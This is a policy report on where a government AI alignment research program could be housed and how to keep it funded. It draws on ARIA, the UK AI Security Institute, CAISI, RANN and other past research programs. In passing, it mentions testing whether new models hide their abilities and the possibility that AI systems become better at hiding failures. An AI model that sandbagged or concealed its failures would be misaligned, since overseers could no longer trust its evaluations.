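Britain wrote more protection into the law that created ARIA, the agency that runs Safeguarded AI. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* bars ministers from dissolving the agency until February 24, 2032, ten years after the act passed. After that, a minister who wants to dissolve ARIA must first consult it and then get the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

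The act also gives ARIA unusual freedom over how it spends. It can offer grants, loans and prizes, buy shares in companies, and fund work outside the United Kingdom. It can give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure, so a failed project is not in itself evidence that ARIA misused its funds.

Two other provisions give ministers considerable power. The act says that the minister "may" make grants to ARIA and may attach conditions, including repayment. It does not require any particular budget, so a hostile minister could keep ARIA legally open and give it almost no money. The law firm Marks & Clerk's *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light* puts the opening budget at no less than £800 million over four years, which covers less than half of the protected period. Ministers can also give ARIA binding directions on grounds of national security.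 That power matters more for an AI program than for most others, because a minister could use it to restrict research on advanced models or stop ARIA from sharing results abroad.

Parliament could also repeal the act. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, while a US president often can't. Lewis cites two other political scientists, Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argue that legal structures are therefore weak protection in two-party parliamentary systems. Politicians in such systems protect a policy better by delivering its benefits early and widely, so that many people would object to losing it.

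Critics of the act objected most to the secrecy it allowed. Ministers exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from government bodies, and from the usual public purchasing rules. They argued that answering requests would burden a small staff that needed to move quickly. Opposition politicians and transparency campaigners replied that DARPA, the agency ARIA was supposed to imitate, has to answer such requests under US law. Ministers can still demand information from ARIA, so the exemption mainly affects people outside government.

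The critics' point is stronger for alignment than for most research, because outsiders need to see why a program turned down a proposal or changed its topics to notice capability capture. ARIA announced that Safeguarded AI was moving toward cybersecurity, but nobody outside the government could have forced it to release the internal reasons. The change also shows that the act protects ARIA but not its individual programs, much as NSF's statute protected NSF but not RANN.

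### Security and standards institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable statute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can reorganize it without asking Parliament. The arrangement also gives the institute influence. Until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change of roles to personal circumstances. Few research funders have had such direct access to a head of government, but that access may not last when the people change.

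The institute has hired well for a government body. It reports more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top specialists despite paying less than private companies. But its best-known alignment researchers could easily leave, and several did.

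The institute's strongest advantage as a host is early access to new models, but it has no legal power to demand this access. Companies share models with it voluntarily, sometimes under research agreements. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month.

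The White House withdrew its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer US position on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of lost access. The interruption was short, but British ministers had no legal power to end it. A law could require companies to provide access as a condition of selling in Britain. A company might then delay a release there, and the US government could still object.

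A mathematician studying why training produces particular aims may never need access to an unreleased model, but a team testing whether a new model hides its abilities can't work without it. The institute tests models itself, so grant recipients in universities may not get the same access. A public program that promises access should therefore get written agreement that its grant recipients will have it.

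Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and managing grants would stretch them too thin. The institute already funds research, and the missing second round of the Alignment Project gives their warning some support. They suggest that it instead work with ARIA on large research bets, helping to choose priorities and lending technical teams. This would separate the people who understand the models from the people who administer the money. It would also make the alignment program depend on two agencies, either of which could lose interest.

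### CAISI and the White House

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Setting standards requires agreement among companies, and an alignment program could use the agency's experience with this to get its results adopted. A bill before Congress would write CAISI into law, but for now it depends on decisions by the executive branch.

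In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change in who directs the center matters more than its new name. Director Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, the Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited the adviser and the cyber director to help manage the center about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which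 cites the news site The Information.

The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress did not have to vote on any of these changes.

A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Coordination is a reasonable concern for a testing body, since the people who decide how to respond to a dangerous model need its results quickly. The administration also treats the tests as confidential. Companies take part voluntarily, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government has not published the rules it finalized in August.

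Alignment grants have a different purpose. Companies and other governments can use a safer training method only if the researchers publish it, so a center that stops publishing can't provide that benefit. Support that depends on closeness to the White House is also fragile, as it was for RANN. CAISI would be a useful technical adviser to an alignment program, but its recent history makes it a poor choice to control the grants.

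### Nonprofits and international bodies

A government can also fund a nonprofit to run the program. AI Forge does part of this through Riverside Research. A nonprofit can match private salaries and hire foreign researchers more easily than most government offices. It can also move quickly, as Resolution did.

The government would have much less control over a nonprofit, because it usually has only the terms of the grant and the threat not to renew it. If it gave Resolution $10 million, for example, it would add less than a tenth to a base grant of $108 million, so Resolution's private funder would still have far more influence over its priorities. The government could ask for more control if it paid most of the costs, but then the nonprofit would depend on the next budget almost as much as an agency does. Its staff would also have less protection than a statute gives.

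An international body would spread this risk, because no single government could close it. Member countries could also share the cost of research that benefits all of them. But they would have to agree on what to fund, and each would want some of the money to go to its own researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's institute could act as an honest broker on technical questions because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. An international body could claim the same advantage, but the 17-day interruption suggests it would also face the same difficulty. Most leading developers are American, so a body without US support could lose access to their models, while US membership would give the US government strong influence over the agenda.

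Governments can get some of the benefits without creating a new body. The Alignment Project combined British, Canadian and Australian support in one fund, and if one partner had withdrawn, the fund would have lost only that partner's contribution.

### When each host is the better choice

A basic-science agency suits theoretical research that takes several years and does not need access to unreleased models. It already has reviewers and relationships with universities, so it can start quickly and train new researchers. The program should have its own budget line and be named in law, because otherwise the agency's leaders can absorb it when money is short. The agency is a poor choice if the government wants officials to set detailed research goals, as RANN's did.

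A security institute is the better host for research that depends on frontier models, as long as ministers value the institute and companies keep cooperating. It needs enough technical staff to manage grants without weakening its testing. A standards agency makes more sense when a method already works and companies need a shared way to measure it. Neither agency should be the only funder of research that might embarrass the government or the companies that provide access to their models.

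A new agency modeled on DARPA is worth the effort when the government expects to spend heavily for a decade and is willing to let managers fail. It needs both a statute and supporters who would notice if it closed. An alignment program at ARIA, Britain's existing agency, could begin without a new law, but it would need a published commitment to alignment and more openness than the 2022 act requires. In the United States, supporters of a new agency would have to persuade Congress that it would do something the existing partners in AI Forge can't.

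A nonprofit is the best choice if pay or hiring rules are the main obstacle and the government can fund a large enough share of the work to insist on publication. An international body is worth considering only after several governments have funded research together, because negotiating its rules could take too long. Until then, a national agency can manage a shared fund.

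## Securing money for long enough

A law can keep an agency open without giving it any money, so a program with a good host still has to secure its budget. The first money is often the easiest to raise, because a fuel shortage or an alarming AI failure gives legislators a reason to spend quickly. A few years later they will be worrying about something else, and many alignment projects need funding for longer than that. A theory of why training produces particular aims may take years to work out, and universities need about five years to train a new researcher.

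### Synthetic fuels and the price of oil

After the Iranian revolution of 1979 led to gasoline shortages in the United States, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to help private companies make substitutes for oil and natural gas, mainly from coal and oil shale. According to *The Death of Synfuels*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, Congress allotted the program $88 billion, with slightly less than $20 billion available immediately. It also set a production target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Meeting that target would have taken ten plants making 50,000 barrels a day each, at a total cost of $35 billion to $45 billion, using technology that nobody had tried at that scale. The Heritage Foundation's 1985 critique, *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, traces the targets to the belief that the world was about to run out of oil.

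In the corporation's founding act, Congress set a closing date in 1997 and let the president close it earlier, but "in no event prior to September 1992". The corporation closed on April 18, 1986.

Oil prices had started to fall in the spring of 1981, according to Resources' *Synfuels*, and by early 1983 producers had 12 to 13 million barrels a day of spare capacity. Synthetic fuel could compete only if oil kept getting more expensive, so companies withdrew their projects. The corporation still had billions of dollars but few projects to spend them on, and budget deficits were growing. In a 1984 message reproduced by the American Presidency Project, President Reagan asked Congress to take back $9 billion of the $19 billion it had appropriated. Congress took back less. EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* gives the amount as $7.2 billion, but the League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard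 Vote* (1985) gives $5.5 billion.

The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported in June that the Senate opposed abolishing the corporation and that the House majority leader had defeated earlier attempts to do so. But environmental groups, which objected to pollution from coal and shale plants, joined fiscal conservatives in opposing the program, and in December Reagan signed the bill that closed it.

The 1992 guarantee failed because Congress can repeal its own laws. Congress cancelled the money that the corporation had not committed, but the Treasury took over its binding agreements, including a promise of up to $620 million to support the price of gas from a coal plant in Louisiana.

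### The Super Collider and the deficit

The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, was not started in response to an emergency. It lost its funding because of the federal deficit. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) reports that the estimated cost rose from a little over $4 billion to $5.9 billion in 1989 and almost $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled the project that October, after the federal government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion.

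Few opponents of the collider criticized the science. But many new members of Congress had campaigned on cutting spending, and in the key House vote, 81 of the 113 freshmen who voted opposed the project. Critics also complained that other countries had contributed little and that the Department of Energy could not accurately track the project's spending. Congress kept paying for the space station, which had many of the same problems but supported far more jobs in far more places.

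An alignment program would also support few jobs, but each grant can produce something useful by itself. Physicists can't use an unfinished collider, while ten finished alignment projects keep their value even if Congress cancels the next ten. A new program should therefore start with self-contained projects and put off building any large facility until its budget is secure.

### The Advanced Technology Program's yearly fight

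Congress created the Advanced Technology Program in 1988 because it worried that American companies were falling behind foreign competitors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses CAISI, ran the program and shared the cost of risky industrial research with companies. Schacht's *The Advanced Technology Program* (2008) gives its yearly funding, and AIP's *Advanced Technology Program* (2000) describes many of the fights over it.

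| Fiscal year | Funding, $ million | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 36.0 | First appropriation |
| 1995 | 340.5 | Peak, after Congress took back about $90 million during the year |
| 1996 | 221.0 | President Clinton vetoed a bill that provided no new money |
| 2000 | 142.6 | The House voted to provide nothing |
| 2004 | 170.5 | The White House and the House both proposed nothing |
| 2007 | 79.0 | The White House, the House and a Senate committee all proposed nothing |
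| 2008 | – | Congress replaced it with a program for smaller companies |

Supporters restored the money each year until 2007, but usually at a lower level. By its last year the program's budget was 77 percent below its peak, before adjusting for inflation. The funding was also unpredictable, though companies were supposed to plan projects of three to five years around it. The 1996 money arrived halfway through the fiscal year. In 1999 Congress at first funded the whole Commerce Department only until June, because of an unrelated dispute over the census.

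Opponents called the program corporate welfare, and its defenders had trouble answering them. NIST's own studies found that its grants sped up research. But GAO concluded in 1995 that NIST's first evaluation made claims that its evidence did not support, and later found that half of the award winners would have continued without the grant. In 1999 and 2000, House appropriators recommended ending the program, saying it had "not produced a body of evidence" to justify its existence. An alignment program that paid for work developers already wanted would be open to the same attack every year, so screening out such proposals would protect its budget as well as its mission.

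Sources disagree on how much federal money the program spent. Schacht's 2008 report gives about $2.4 billion, while *The Technology Innovation Program* (Schacht 2010) gives $1.6 billion. The higher figure is more likely, since the yearly appropriations add up to $2.6 billion. The replacement program did not last either, and Congress stopped funding it in fiscal 2012.

### Authorized but never appropriated

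NSF's technology directorate was also a response to foreign competition, this time from China. Most of its authorized funding never came. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) shows that Congress authorized $16.3 billion for the directorate over fiscal 2023 to 2027. Another $4 billion for fellowships in key technologies brings the total to the usual figure of about $20 billion. The table compares the directorate's own share with what it received. The figures come from Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, and, for 2025 and the 2027 request, from CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026).

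| Fiscal year | Authorized, $ million | Received, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,500 | about 880 | 59% |
| 2024 | 3,350 | 618 | 18% |
| 2025 | 3,550 | 618 | 17% |
| 2026 | 3,800 | 901 | 24% |
| 2027 | 4,100 | Undecided; the White House requested 350 | – |

Over the first four years, NSF's TIP Directorate received about $3.0 billion, or 25 percent of the $12.2 billion authorized. *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF’s TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts only $410 million in extra appropriations by mid-2025. The rest came out of NSF's regular budget.

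Cuts elsewhere in NSF paid for some of the difference. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave NSF's main research account the same amount as in 2024. Within that total, according to Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, NSF raised the technology directorate's budget by $283 million and cut six older directorates by a total of $860 million. Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but NSF cut all six by more than that. The technology directorate's gain accounts for only a third of their losses, and most of the rest went to polar research, cross-agency programs and administration. Biologists who lost grants will probably still blame the technology directorate, as NSF's scientists blamed RANN.

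Three laws authorized large increases for NSF between fiscal 2003 and 2013, and in each period Congress appropriated less than it had authorized. An agency that hires staff and announces a large alignment program based only on an authorization may have to take the money from its other programs.

### The budget outlook for 2027

The White House has requested about $4.0 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, less than half of the $8.75 billion Congress provided for 2026. The House bill would provide $7.0 billion, according to the social science association COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate bills appeared in mid-November after a long delay, and that Congress has until December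 11 to agree.

Congress will probably reject most of the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation. It faced a similar request for fiscal 2026, when the White House asked for $3.9 billion for the agency, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, concludes that the appropriations committees kept defending the agency even as its standing in the executive branch collapsed.

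However, an appropriation no longer guarantees that researchers will receive the money. In July 2026 lawmakers questioned the White House science adviser about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and the adviser claimed not to know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Congress has not settled the clauses that would limit such delays, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, a campaign group.

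AI is doing better than most subjects in federal funding. For fiscal 2026 the White House wanted to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent but raise its AI research funding by 3 percent, to $655 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes a 2027 request that would cut NIST's budget by 54 percent while raising CAISI's from about $11 million to $27 million. The government has also pledged $5 billion from NSF, NASA and other agencies to promote the use of AI in science.

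Very little of this money is for alignment. The $5 billion is for speeding up research with AI, and the CAISI increase is mainly for testing models. In its report on the 2026 budget, the Senate committee supported research on AI transparency and interpretability but did not specify an amount. An alignment program presented as AI research would be in the safest part of the budget, but it would have to compete there with more popular work on what AI can do.

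### How much fewer votes would help

Suppose a program faces a vote every year, and each vote has a probability *p* of closing it. Its chance of surviving *n* votes is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each vote has a 10 percent chance of ending a program, the program's chance of surviving ten yearly votes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If it faces a vote only every five years, at the end of years five and ten, its chance is 0.9², or 81 percent.

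The 10 percent annual risk of a program ending is only an illustration, but it is plausible. If constant, it implies an average life of ten years. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation lasted about 6 years, RANN about 7 and the Advanced Technology Program about 17, an average of 10. But these programs all ended, so they overstate the risk for programs in general.

The comparison is less solid on another point, because it assumes that a vote every five years is no more dangerous than a yearly one. A five-year renewal is a larger decision. It involves more money at once, and opponents have time to prepare. The two schedules are equally safe when

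(1 − p)² = 0.9¹⁰,

which gives a risk of about 41 percent per vote. Five-year votes are therefore better as long as each carries less than a 41 percent chance of closure. That leaves a good deal of room, but a renewal that fell just after a hostile election could use it up.

The risk of closure also changes with time. Legislators are unlikely to close a program while they remember why they created it. Suppose the risk is 5 percent a year for the first five years and 15 percent a year after that. The chance of lasting ten years is then almost the same as before, but a guarantee helps much more if it covers the later years.

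| Years without a vote | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Years 1 to 5 | 44% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 77% |

A five-year funding guarantee signed when public concern is highest covers the years when the program needs it least. Supporters would do better to use that moment to secure money for the period after those five years.

Survival is also a crude measure. Under the formula, the Advanced Technology Program would count as a success in every year from 1996 to 2007, even though its budget shrank by almost two-thirds over that period.

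### Ways to commit money

**Multi-year appropriations.** US agencies usually have a deadline for committing appropriated money to recipients, often one year. The White House's budget proposal *National Science Foundation* (2026) would give the agency until September 2028 to commit $3.4 billion of fiscal 2027 research money, except for up to $500 million for polar research, which would have no deadline. With longer-lasting money, an agency can wait for good proposals and keep making grants when the next budget is late.

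All the money counts against one year's spending limit, so five years at $50 million uses up $250 million that other programs will want. A large unspent balance also attracts budget cutters, as it did in 1984. A frightened legislature may offer emergency money, but supporters should be careful about accepting it. In fiscal 2025 Congress labeled $234 million for NSF's large facilities as emergency funding, and President Trump cancelled it by declaring that it was not for a real emergency.

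**Paying grants in full at the start.** An agency can commit a grant's whole cost when it signs, or commit one year at a time and rely on future budgets for the rest. Suppose a program has $20 million a year and makes four-year grants of $1 million each. It can start 20 projects each year if it pays in full, or 80 projects in the first year if it pays each one $250,000 a year. If Congress ends the program after two years, paying in full leaves 40 projects with enough money to finish, while paying yearly leaves 80 projects with only half the money they need.

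When Congress replaced the Advanced Technology Program, the new law required NIST to keep supporting the old program's awards. Most of the new program's first-year money went to those awards.

Paying in full means funding fewer teams at the start, and the program manager loses an easy way to stop a project that has drifted toward capabilities work. The manager can keep some control by committing the full amount but releasing it in stages, under conditions written into the grant. Even a signed grant is not completely safe, since the government terminated many in 2025. But an agency can often pay in full without a new law, so paying in full is the best place for an alignment program to start.

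**Endowments.** A government can also give a program a lump sum to invest. At a 4 percent return after inflation, a program that spends $25 million a year forever needs

25 / 0.04 = $625 million.

A program that plans to spend all its money over ten years needs only about $203 million. Despite its name, the National Endowment for the Humanities depends on yearly appropriations, which were $207 million in fiscal 2026 according to CGS.

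An endowment held by an independent body gives the strongest protection against yearly votes because it removes them. It is also the hardest to win, since legislators have to find the whole sum at once and then give up most of their influence over it. If the trustees choose a poor research agenda, nobody outside can easily make them change it. A ten-year fund is a more reasonable request than a permanent one, because alignment research may look entirely different in ten years.

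**Matched philanthropic money.** A foundation can promise to match each dollar that the government appropriates. If each side pays $10 million a year, legislators who cut the public half also lose the private half, so saving $10 million takes $20 million away from research. This should make the program harder to cut.

Matching funds have not reliably protected past programs. Companies put about $2.2 billion of their own money into Advanced Technology Program projects, and the House still voted repeatedly to end the program. Texas helped pay for the Super Collider, and Congress still cancelled it. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program planned to get a quarter of its budget from philanthropy, and it closed to new proposals after two rounds. Matching can even weaken a program's case, because critics will ask why the partner doesn't pay for everything. That question is harder to answer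 when the partner is a company that profits from the results than when it is a foundation. But a foundation will want a say in what the program funds, and it can lose interest as quickly as a government can.

**Several governments in one fund.** Suppose four governments pay equal shares, and each has a 10 percent chance every year of dropping out for good. After ten years the chance that all four have left is

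(1 − 0.9¹⁰)⁴ = 0.18,

compared with 65 percent for a program with one government behind it. The expected budget is the same in both cases, about 35 percent of the original. Pooling makes it much less likely that the work will stop completely, but it does not bring in more money on average. The governments' decisions are also unlikely to be independent, because one departure gives the others an excuse to follow.

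The Large Hadron Collider, the Super Collider's European rival, is the usual example in favor of shared funding. According to CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled*, it was the only remaining candidate for a new machine of its kind after the cancellation. CERN's member states, which share the laboratory's costs under a treaty, went on to build it. But shared funding was not its only advantage, because CERN already had a tunnel to put it in. The main drawback of sharing is slow negotiation. The Alignment Project largely avoided this, but it has held only one round of grants.

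### Stopping a program that fails

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is also the best argument against all of these instruments. If Congress had been unable to break its promise of 1980, the corporation could have gone on until 1992 subsidizing fuel that cost far more than oil. The easier it is to stop a program, the less a government wastes when the original idea turns out to be wrong. Alignment programs can also turn out to be mistaken, since their methods may not work on newer models, companies may start paying for the same research, or the money may drift into capabilities research.

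This argument is right about the production targets, but it does not justify yearly votes. The problem began with the program's design. Resources argues that the corporation should have aimed to learn which technologies worked, and that Congress misjudged the problem at the start and then overreacted by giving up almost all support. One project the corporation supported, the Cool Water plant in California, was turning coal into gas and generating electricity from it with little environmental harm. A cheaper program built around experiments like that one would have been easier to defend when oil prices fell.

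The price of oil also gave Congress a clear signal, and alignment has no equivalent. A year without a serious AI incident could mean that the systems are safe, or that they have become better at hiding their failures. Legislators who took a quiet year as proof that the program was unnecessary might close it just before they needed it. They should therefore base the decision to stop on evidence about the program's own work, collected at a time set in advance.

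Two kinds of clause can do this. A *sunset clause* ends a program on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so the program's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote. A *review clause* requires someone to evaluate the program by a certain date. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a sunset date, but it was set for 17 years after the corporation's creation and did not depend on whether the fuel was worth making.

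Reviews have to come before the decisions they are meant to inform. By law, the National Academies must review NSF's technology directorate in 2028, six years after its founding. But the directorate's five-year authorization runs out in September 2027, so Congress will have to decide on renewal without the review. ITIF wants GAO to review the directorate every two years. That would fix the timing, but many alignment projects would run longer than two years, and such frequent reviews could bring back the uncertainty of a yearly vote. A review in the third year of a five-year program is a better compromise.

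The review also needs a consequence. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* says agencies must immediately report any cost overrun above 10 percent. A similar rule would not have saved the Super Collider, because The Washington Post reported in 1989 that the project's cost could rise by 30 percent, and Congress kept funding it for four more years. Under a useful clause, a program with a good review could continue for another five years unless the legislature votes to end it. After a bad review, the program would stop making new grants and finish existing ones with money set aside at the start.

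Someone other than the host agency should carry out the review, since Congress never fully trusted NIST's evaluations of its own program. The reviewers should copy GAO's method of comparing the companies that won Advanced Technology Program awards with those that nearly won. GAO found that half of the near winners had gone ahead without federal money, though more slowly. The Alignment Project could make a similar comparison using the 41 shortlisted proposals it did not fund. If most of those teams found money elsewhere and did the same research, the program is adding little. If most of them gave up, its supporters will have the kind of evidence the Advanced Technology Program lacked.

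## Choosing staff and projects and getting results used

Once a program has money, its success depends on the people who choose its projects and on whether anyone uses the results. The evidence on both is unusually good for RANN because GAO audited it while it was still running. NSF later started a longer-lived program, the Engineering Research Centers. Its first managers were two RANN veterans, who ran it differently from RANN.

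### How GAO audited RANN

In September 1973 Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NSF, asked for a review of how the agency managed RANN. GAO published the review in November 1975. Its auditors traced how RANN had developed two of its research programs, checked how ten projects planned to get their results used, and studied the education and careers of 80 managers.

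They also sent questionnaires to all 2,103 people and organizations that had submitted a formal proposal by June 1974. RANN had funded 908 of them and rejected 1,195. GAO took the first 465 replies from the funded group and the first 418 from the rejected group, then analyzed random samples of 130 and 120. Its margin of error of 7.5 percentage points applies only to the people who sent those first replies, about half of the funded applicants and a third of the rejected ones. People with the strongest opinions may have replied first, so the most convincing complaints are the ones that funded researchers also made.

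### Who chose the projects

NSF designed RANN to start with a national problem and invite research on it. In practice, about 93 percent of its 1,829 awards in fiscal 1971 to 1974 went to proposals researchers submitted on their own initiative. Eleven calls for proposals in fiscal 1973 and 1974 attracted 2,014 applications and led to 106 awards, about one for every 19.

The odds were much better outside these competitions. RANN funded 49 percent of the 2,497 formal proposals it finished handling between July 1971 and March 1974. One reason is that researchers often called the program manager or sent a short draft before applying, and the manager encouraged some and discouraged others. A quarter of the managers told GAO that they judged these drafts on their own. Much of the selection took place before any outside expert had read a proposal.

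The manager then picked the outside reviewers, weighed their comments and recommended a decision. Only 9 percent of funded researchers and 4 percent of rejected ones thought the manager alone should pick the reviewers. More than half of the funded researchers wanted the names to come from an independently chosen list. They had won grants under the existing system, so they had little reason to resent it.

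Rejected applicants learned little from the process. More than half received only a general statement, and 62 percent said the criticisms did not justify the decision or were too vague to assess. About 88 percent of funded researchers expected to apply again, compared with 52 percent of rejected ones. An alignment program would have trouble bringing in people from other fields if half of them gave up after one form letter.

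NSF's director had said that the users of the research were mostly state and local governments and companies, but those groups supplied only about 23 percent of the reviewers. Universities and federal agencies supplied 63 percent. Although a professor could judge whether a study of city services was sound, a city manager would know better whether anyone would act on it. RANN's managers did report that the users named in a proposal had helped evaluate it in about 61 percent of awards.

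NSF accepted most of the criticism. It promised to tell reviewers which proposals had won, to explain rejections more fully, and to test ways of checking the managers' choices. The National Science Board decided that, starting in 1976, researchers could read the exact text of the reviews of their proposals, without the reviewers' names. But NSF warned that every extra check takes time. RANN had decided about 80 percent of its awards within six months, and more than nine in ten researchers wanted an answer at least that fast.

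### Who chose the topics and the staff

RANN had no formal procedure for developing a research program. To plan its work on land use, it paid for a two-week workshop in 1972. Half of the 46 participants were academics, and four represented state or local governments. The participants proposed 60 topics, and RANN adopted about half. GAO then contacted groups that had testified to Congress on land use, including the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Grange, which represented about 600,000 farmers and rural residents. The groups either had never heard of RANN or didn't know it paid for research on land use. A former Interior Department adviser said RANN presented other agencies with ready-made programs.

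RANN consulted more widely on revenue sharing, the federal policy of giving money to states and cities. It sent a draft call for proposals to 50 outside reviewers but gave them only ten days to comment. About 20 replied in time, and four-fifths of those worked for federal agencies or Congress.

RANN's officials kept some groups out of writing the call because anyone who might apply for the money had a conflict of interest. The same problem is serious in alignment, where the people who know the most about a topic are usually the likely applicants. One RANN division director suggested a sensible compromise, letting everyone help identify broad problems but keeping potential applicants away from the final text. DARPA's AI Forge avoids the conflict by not letting the companies that helped choose its topics apply for its grants.

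Staff quality was not the problem. The 80 managers held 184 degrees, including 44 doctorates, and had worked a combined 1,208 years before joining RANN, 327 of them in industry. RANN hired 59 of its 68 permanent managers directly, without the usual civil service competition. Its directors preferred candidates their own staff recommended.

NSF resisted only one of GAO's recommendations, that RANN check the government's lists of qualified applicants first. NSF said that the best candidates often weren't on the lists and that using them took too long. Its argument is stronger for alignment, since senior researchers are scarce and private employers can hire them in weeks. But hiring through personal referrals has a drawback in a small field, where the managers, reviewers and applicants may already know each other. A program can keep the power to hire quickly and still advertise every post.

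### Planning for use

The clearest failure GAO found was an experiment in nursing homes. RANN gave $373,700 to a team that sent nurses on routine and emergency visits and had them transmit medical data to a doctor. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, generally paid for a nurse's services only if a doctor supervised in person, which removed the benefit of sending nurses. The program manager knew about this rule when considering the project, but the proposal didn't mention it, and no hospital, nursing home or insurer reviewed the proposal. Hospitals and nursing homes had no interest in copying the system.

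A project on earthquake safety went better. Researchers with $954,100 from NSF did studies for a committee of engineers reviewing Boston's building code. The chief engineer of the state's code office said the results let the committee lower the risk classification of certain buildings and soils. The team reached the people who wrote the rules, although it had no real plan for doing so until its fourth award, three and a half years after the first.

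In May 1974 RANN asked applicants to name their users, estimate demand, identify barriers and list the steps needed to get the results adopted. GAO checked four awards made that August, and only one, a $184,500 study of how to reduce the fuel consumption of tractor-trailers, had a plan organized this way. The team planned a review board with two members each from NSF, the Department of Transportation, the American Trucking Association, and the makers of tractors and trailers. RANN's truck research later led to the wind deflectors that the National Academies credit with saving fuel. The planning may have helped, but truckers also had an obvious reason to want lower fuel bills.

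GAO's survey suggests that the truck study was unusual. About 83 percent of funded researchers said they had a plan for getting their results used, but only half of those named a specific user, and fewer than a third planned to have users evaluate the results. Of the 150 users whose replies GAO analyzed, 76 percent wanted to help evaluate the results, but only 34 percent had been asked. Few wanted to help do the research.

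NSF replied that GAO had no theory of how research influences decisions. It argued that a single project rarely settles anything, so RANN should plan for use across a group of related projects and not require every researcher to estimate the market. It added that some research has to create its own users, because nobody wants a technology before it exists. These points are fair and apply to much early alignment work, but they don't excuse the nursing home project, because its manager already knew what would stop people from using the results. NSF made the guidelines mandatory in 1975 and commissioned a study of 120 projects to learn what predicted use.

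GAO (1977) found in March of that year that NSF had followed up more on reviewing than on planning. NSF had new policies on choosing reviewers, releasing reviews and handling proposals on time, and it planned to make documented searches of the civil service lists. It was still revising its guidelines on the use of results, and it had no formal procedures to ensure that interested groups could influence new programs. Five months later NSF's director proposed replacing RANN, which left little time to see whether the changes worked.

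### The Engineering Research Centers

Lynn Preston, an economist at RANN, learned to distrust proposals by visiting researchers who had won large awards for work across several disciplines. A few were carrying on with their usual research, according to the ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*. At that time, NSF normally made a grant and relied on scientific journals to judge the results. When it began the Engineering Research Centers in 1984, it assigned Preston to design a way to supervise them.

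Each center was a university group that worked with companies on a large engineering problem and trained students to do such work. The National Academy of Engineering advised NSF to commit to funding each center for five years at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, with a detailed review after three years. The ERC Association reports that the academy also preferred a few well-funded centers to many poorly funded ones, much as RANN's advisers had.

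NSF chose six centers from 142 proposals in the first round. They shared $10 million in fiscal 1985, an average of $1.7 million each. By fiscal 1988 the average was $2.4 million for 14 centers, still slightly below the recommended minimum. Heppenheimer's *NSF to Grade Engineering Centers Soon* reported that in 1987 the program's managers expected $48 million for the following year and as many as 25 centers by 1990, but the 1988 budget was $33.2 million.

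The centers signed cooperative agreements that let them choose their methods but tied each year's money to stated goals. Teams of outside experts from universities and industry visited every year. When one center ignored the goals in its proposal, NSF paid half of the next year's money and held the rest until the center changed its research plan.

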